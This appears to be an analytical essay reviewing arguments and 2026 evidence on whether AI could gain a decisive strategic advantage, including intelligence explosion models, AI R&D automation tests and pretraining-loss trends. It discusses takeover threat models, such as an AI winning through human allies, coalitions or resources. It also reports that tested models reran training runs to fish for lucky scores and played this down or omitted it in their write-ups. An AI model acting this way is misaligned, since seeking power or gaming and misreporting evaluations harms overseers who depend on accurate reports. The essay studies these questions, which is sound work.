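Kokotajlo compares the competitors to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, and if the wind provides most of the acceleration, the delay shrinks. A company that gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources will find it very hard to keep a three-year lead while everyone speeds up.

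Kokotajlo still thought that a short lead could be decisive during rapid progress. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. By Raschka's measure, Kimi is 0.25 years behind, just below Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, and Ergo is 0.48 years behind, just inside it. But that range applies to a world where technology is advancing far faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution.

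Christiano objected that a company can't hoard its discoveries and also grow quickly. It needs chips, energy and other companies' inventions, and it can buy more of them if it sells what it has. Competitors that trade would therefore grow much faster. Similarly, KatjaGrace remarked that a lone inventor of writing probably shouldn't have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power. But a company can sometimes sell the benefits of a discovery without revealing it. For example, people can pay to use a closed AI model without learning how it works.

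A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that research might speed up more than spying and leaks do, because spying and leaks depend on people, and that secrets would then last long enough to matter. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader but wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect he had overlooked.

Another commenter distinguished a "broad" advantage, spread over many capabilities, from a "tall" one, overwhelming in a single important capability. If intelligence is a single skill, any lead is broad. If it is many skills, developers who specialise in different ones could each have a tall advantage, and whether one of them could dominate would depend on whether it had specialised in the right skill. The others would still be ahead in their own specialities, so they could bargain with it or combine against it.

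Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that building such a lead would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of larger ones, so a company that could influence a government wouldn't have to be stronger than it.

The reading group discussed an extreme case of this, the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires in the 16th century. One member thought it showed what a few hundred people with better technology could do. Others pointed out that European diseases had killed many of the defenders and that many local people had fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have human allies too. The case supports the emphasis on building coalitions, which mattered at least as much as better weapons. It is a poor guide to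 the size of the gap, because nobody knows how much of the victory was due to disease.

One reader of the review suggested using economic output to set an upper limit on what domination requires. An AI with resources equal to more than half of the world economy could probably win by ordinary military force, even without a special talent for persuasion or knowledge of a hidden weakness in human society. With such advantages, it might need far less. The estimate is crude, but it is one of the few proposals that limit the gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world without assuming anything about how intelligence works.

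### Could power jump while ability rises smoothly?

Power could rise suddenly if it depends on crossing a threshold, as in the earlier example of boats. AI Impacts replies that the spending needed to reach a valuable threshold uses up much of the gain, and cites nuclear weapons as some support. The first atomic bombs were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

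AI Impacts adds that even if sudden gains in value were common, we would still need a reason to expect AI in particular to cause one. One possible reason is that domination involves a contest. A chess player who improves steadily from 100 Elo points below an opponent to 300 points above goes from an expected score of 36% to one of 85%. The results change smoothly, but a modest improvement turns a likely loser into a likely winner. If the prize is control of everything, a small lead could have enormous consequences.

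The argument about spending also applies to people who want to keep an AI below the threshold. If a certain level of hacking skill would let an AI dominate, everyone else has a strong reason to improve their security until that level is no longer enough. This would widen the gap, but only if people noticed the danger and acted in time.

People might disagree about how large a technological lead world domination requires. Members of a reading group argued about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by using its few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. They could not settle the question, even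 though the case was well documented and nearly seventy years old.

Christiano described a different kind of jump, in which the world suddenly comes to value a resource that had seemed unimportant. If the capacity to do AI research turned out to be worth more than nearly everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could suddenly hold 90% of them. He thought this was unlikely, and that clear communication about what AI could do would make it even less likely. If investors and governments saw the change coming, they would compete for that capacity early, and its price would rise before one company could own most of it.

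### Where does AI stand on these abilities?

AI systems don't yet have any of the superpowers on Bostrom's list, because they don't exceed the rest of civilisation combined at any of them. They are already ahead of skilled individuals in parts of several abilities and behind in others.

| Ability | Level with skilled people or ahead | Behind, or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Technology research | Finding proofs that a computer can check | Judging open-ended work, handling apparatus |
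| Hacking | Speed and cost of some attacks | Overcoming the world's combined defences |
| Predicting events | Traditional forecasting questions | Foreseeing how rivals will respond over years |
| Strategising | Unfamiliar games with fixed rules | Running an organisation for years |
| Social skills | | Earning trust, building coalitions |
| Economic productivity | Well-defined tasks, such as analysing a data centre | Most specialist work to an employer's standard |
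| Intelligence amplification | Programming tasks with clear results | Open-ended AI research |

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Because the model is open-weight, no single developer controls this hacking ability, and defenders can use it to find weaknesses too. An AI can therefore be far better than most people at hacking without having much of an advantage over its rivals.

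The row for social skills has empty space because good measurements are lacking, not because AI has been shown to be bad at them. It is much easier to test an AI in a conversation than to test whether people would follow its lead for years. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Most of the skills that would make an agent strategically superhuman are open-ended. If domination requires them, AI may have much further to go than one would guess from its best scores, unless it can use the abilities it already has to gain the rest.

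## Could skill at AI research supply the missing abilities?

An AI that is bad at persuasion or planning could still gain those abilities if it is good enough at AI research to build a successor that has them. It could then use intelligence amplification, one of Bostrom's six superpowers, to gain the other five. The many-skills view would lose much of its force, because developers would have to supply only that one ability.

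### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguished a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building other systems. *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the reading group on his book, summarises how he applied this to three kinds of superintelligence. One thinks as people do but much faster, one consists of many smaller minds working together, and one can do things that people can't do at all. They are good at different tasks. For example, a person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. But Bostrom thought all three kinds have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others.

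Suppose that the uneven AI in the four-ability example, with scores of 160, 120, 80 and 40, is best at AI research. If domination requires 150 in all four abilities, its weakest is 110 points short. Indirect reach reduces how much of that distance people have to cover, although a successor would still need 150 in all four. If a research score of 160 is enough to design that successor, people don't have to cover any more of the distance themselves.

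Bostrom was describing systems already far more capable than people, so his claim doesn't settle whether an AI near human level could do the same.

### An explosion without general intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". His machine has every ability from the start. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, showed that the argument can begin with much less. He replaced intelligence with two capacities, G and H, and made three assumptions:

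1. When G increases, the ability to create systems with G increases at least in proportion.
2. People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
3. Large enough increases in G can always produce certain small increases in H, a capacity that people care about.

It follows that G will explode, and H with it, unless something like a war or a deliberate halt prevents it. In the example MIRI quoted against Davis, G is programming ability and H is some kind of reasoning. Chalmers's list of capacities people care about includes doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world. Most of these don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only to the extent that they correlate with a capacity that does.

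What remains of the single-skill view is the assumption that links G to H. Chalmers called the question of which capacities correlate "nontrivial", and warned that correlations among people might not hold in machines. But he needed the link to hold only within one type of system that somebody could build, not in every possible mind. G also doesn't have to correlate with H itself, only with the capacity to create systems that have H.

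That second concession makes the experiments on transfer less damaging to his argument than they first appear. The experiments tested whether a model that practises mathematics also gets better at other things. But even if practising programming didn't make a model any more persuasive, it could still write the program that trains a persuasive model.

Chalmers himself thought the most crucial assumption was that of proportional increases. He imagined a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gave enough support for such assumptions about growth.

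### When does improvement feed on itself?

According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom defined growth in intelligence as "optimization power" (the effort going into improvement) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Better AI increases the effort, but the remaining problems may also get harder.

A simple model shows when one outpaces the other. Assume that AI does all the research and that AI of twice the quality does twice as much research per month. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, AI quality rises by *r* doublings. The next doubling of the total takes twice as much work, but the AI now works 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as fast, so it takes 2/2<sup>*r*</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go like this:

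| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | AI quality after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 256 times the original |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 4 times |

Growth speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. With an *r* of 2, quality becomes infinite after 24 months, so the model must stop applying before then. With an *r* of 0.5, the AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

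The history of science gives some reason to expect a low *r*. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a reader, PhilGoetz, reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which he guessed was about as much as the number of scientists had grown. On those figures, the extra scientists added almost nothing to the rate of significant advances. PhilGoetz blamed a shortage of attention, since researchers can read only so many papers and mostly read the ones others already cite. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, thought people had used up the easy problems. The experiment that won a Nobel Prize was fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable one was extremely hard.

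Copies of one AI system could each read everything the others wrote, which would relieve a shortage of attention. But they would still run out of easy problems, and sooner than people do.

### A second ability that learns slowly

The model has only one kind of quality. Suppose instead that an AI scores 100 at research and 100 at winning people's trust, and that it needs 150 at each to dominate. Its research score grows as in the top row of the table. Its trust score grows by 10% a year, because every lesson takes months of dealing with real people.

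After 22.5 months, the AI's research score is 25,600 and its trust score is about 120. Trust reaches 150 only after four years and three months, and a higher *r* wouldn't bring that date forward. If strength in research can make up for weakness in trust, the average reaches 150 in about seven months, and the geometric mean a couple of weeks later. As in the earlier comparison of averages, the slow ability matters greatly only if it is a strict bottleneck.

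Someone who expects an explosion can also reject the fixed 10%, because a brilliant AI researcher could design a system that learns more from each encounter. If it learned five times as much, trust would reach 150 in about ten months. This objection depends on whether research can improve the ability to learn from experience. Mantell and Stewart reported in July 2026 that AI still struggled with this on a benchmark that uses a complex board game. By September, GPT-6 Astra was working out the rules of small unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, so the weakness may already be shrinking.

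An ability that develops slowly is a bigger obstacle if research depends on it. Choosing a good research question, for instance, may take judgement that people acquire by watching long projects succeed or fail. If an AI had to wait for that judgement to develop, its research skill would improve just as slowly, and the feedback might never start.

### Can AI do AI research?

The best tests so far suggest that AI research requires several abilities, and that current systems have only some of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared each model's best method with a recent one by human researchers, which lets a model learn from its earlier mistakes. The human method was published too late for either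 model to have seen it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

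The models had difficulties beyond coming up with ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the human method during training, yet neither matched its result. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for experiments. The papers' own authors then marked the agents' results as they would conference submissions. One received an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

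The agents did all the engineering without help, and they proposed ideas much like those of the human authors. But they dismissed these ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They went through dozens of rounds of automated review without an acceptance, and responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

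The markers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a tiny sample. Still, these failures look much like those in Epoch AI's test. They are failures of judgement and persistence, which a program can't easily mark.

Those who expect an explosion can reply that AI doesn't need every research skill while people can supply the rest. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model from fairly vague instructions. It also reports that Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in work its Claude models can handle. Anthropic added that no AI yet designs its own successor without human help.

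A small human share of the work can still be a bottleneck, so how much faster the whole process has become is more informative. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa that this implies a speed-up of more than twofold for individual researchers, though far less than eightfold. METR found that progress at the company as a whole had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was the main reason. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

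These results are consistent if AI already speeds up research a good deal by doing the engineering, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. The models are also changing quickly. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

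### The pretraining-loss record

If one process produces most of AI systems' abilities, an AI could raise them all by improving that process. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that learning to predict a huge body of data is such a process. He thinks the techniques that seem to produce separate abilities mostly harness what a model gains from this learning.

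Developers measure this learning by pretraining loss. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the piece that came next. The loss on a single piece is about 0.69 if the model gave the right piece a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale.

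In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code that the models hadn't trained on. Cotra and Denain calculated for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the right piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen by about 17% a year since.

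A feedback loop could produce a bend like this, but so could other things. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models. When it succeeded, the gains from two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power could have arrived all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small. If gw's explanation is right, the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a feedback loop would keep it going, so the next few models should help to tell the two apart.

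Even if AI did cause the acceleration, its other abilities need not have improved seven times as fast. Loss is an average, and very different changes can produce the same average. Suppose 95% of a text is routine and 5% depends on understanding somebody's plan, and a model's loss is 0.5 on the routine part and 3 on the rest.

| | Loss on routine text | Loss on text that depends on a plan | Average loss |
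|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.625 |
| Better at routine text only | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| Better at following plans only | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

The two improved models have the same average loss, although only one understands plans any better. OpenAI's sample is also all code, so loss on it doesn't directly measure how well a model understands people or politics.

Abilities can also improve while the loss stays nearly the same. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although the models learned to reason at length in that time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but a capability score of 149 rather than 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and error.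 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss leaves out this later stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much such later work contributes. Among open-weight reasoning models that predict text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's general index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. Better prediction would account for roughly the other half of the progress if the result also holds for closed models, but Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that it does.

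Pachocki's view has support. Lorica notes that lower losses have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and Kaplan says the loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Lowering the loss may therefore improve many abilities without showing when a model will gain the last one it needs for domination.

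### Data from outside the laboratory

Persuasion, politics and physical work may depend on data that no amount of computing can produce. An AI can test a new training method on its own chips, but it can't find out whether a coalition will hold together without forming one.

Past progress shows how much data can matter. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) took public recipes for training models and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Improvements in the recipes cut the computing power needed to reach the same ability by a factor of 3.7, while improvements in the text cut it by a factor of 12. Patel and Han measured ability with ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, so the ratio could be different for harder tasks or larger models.

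The text had improved partly because people gathered more of it, which supports the objection, and partly because they filtered it better, which an AI could do inside the laboratory. Chalmers's argument also suggests a reply, which is that the AI doesn't need to be good at persuasion or handling objects if it can design something that learns them quickly. Such fast learning is possible, since people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. Developers can also learn about persuasion from customers' conversations with their models.

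This reply is strongest for physical work, where a robot can practise all day and the best control systems have lately been improving very fast. It is weakest for politics, because better design can help an AI learn more from each election or war but can't increase the number of elections and wars. An AI could still pay experienced people to do its politics, as Bostrom suggested, if they were willing to work for it.

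### Experiments and computing power

Even pure AI research needs experiments, and those need chips. If a project takes 80 days of thinking and programming and 20 days of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks and programs ten times as fast finishes it in 28 days. Even an infinitely fast AI would still wait 20 days for the experiments, so the project can go at most five times as fast.

A shortage of chips also weakens the feedback. Suppose research output is the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the labour then multiplies output by only 1.41. In the earlier model, *r* would have to be above 2, rather than 1, for growth to speed up.

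Davidson, whose estimate of the compute gap came up earlier, now works at Forethought, a research group that studies intelligence explosions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps and asks what METR's assessment of Anthropic implies about each.

| Step in the loop | How Davidson changed his mind |
|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
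| More labour increases the total research effort | Slightly stronger, but chips may still limit it later |
| More effort makes AI more capable | A bit stronger |

Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed although the computing power it used for training grew no faster than before. Davidson takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without extra chips. He finds it more plausible that chips will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and he admits that the evidence doesn't test this more moderate view. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

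Some improvements also help mainly very large models. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson describes a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but makes runs 100,000 times as large 4 times as efficient. An AI with a fixed supply of chips could never get the larger benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he accepts that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone. But he expects the effect to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for growth in computing power to inflate the figures much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

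Davidson adds that automated research would make progress much faster even if progress never accelerated. With an *r* of 0.5, the four doublings in the earlier table took 87 months. A workforce that was twelve times as productive from the start would finish them in about seven months, though each doubling would still take longer than the one before.
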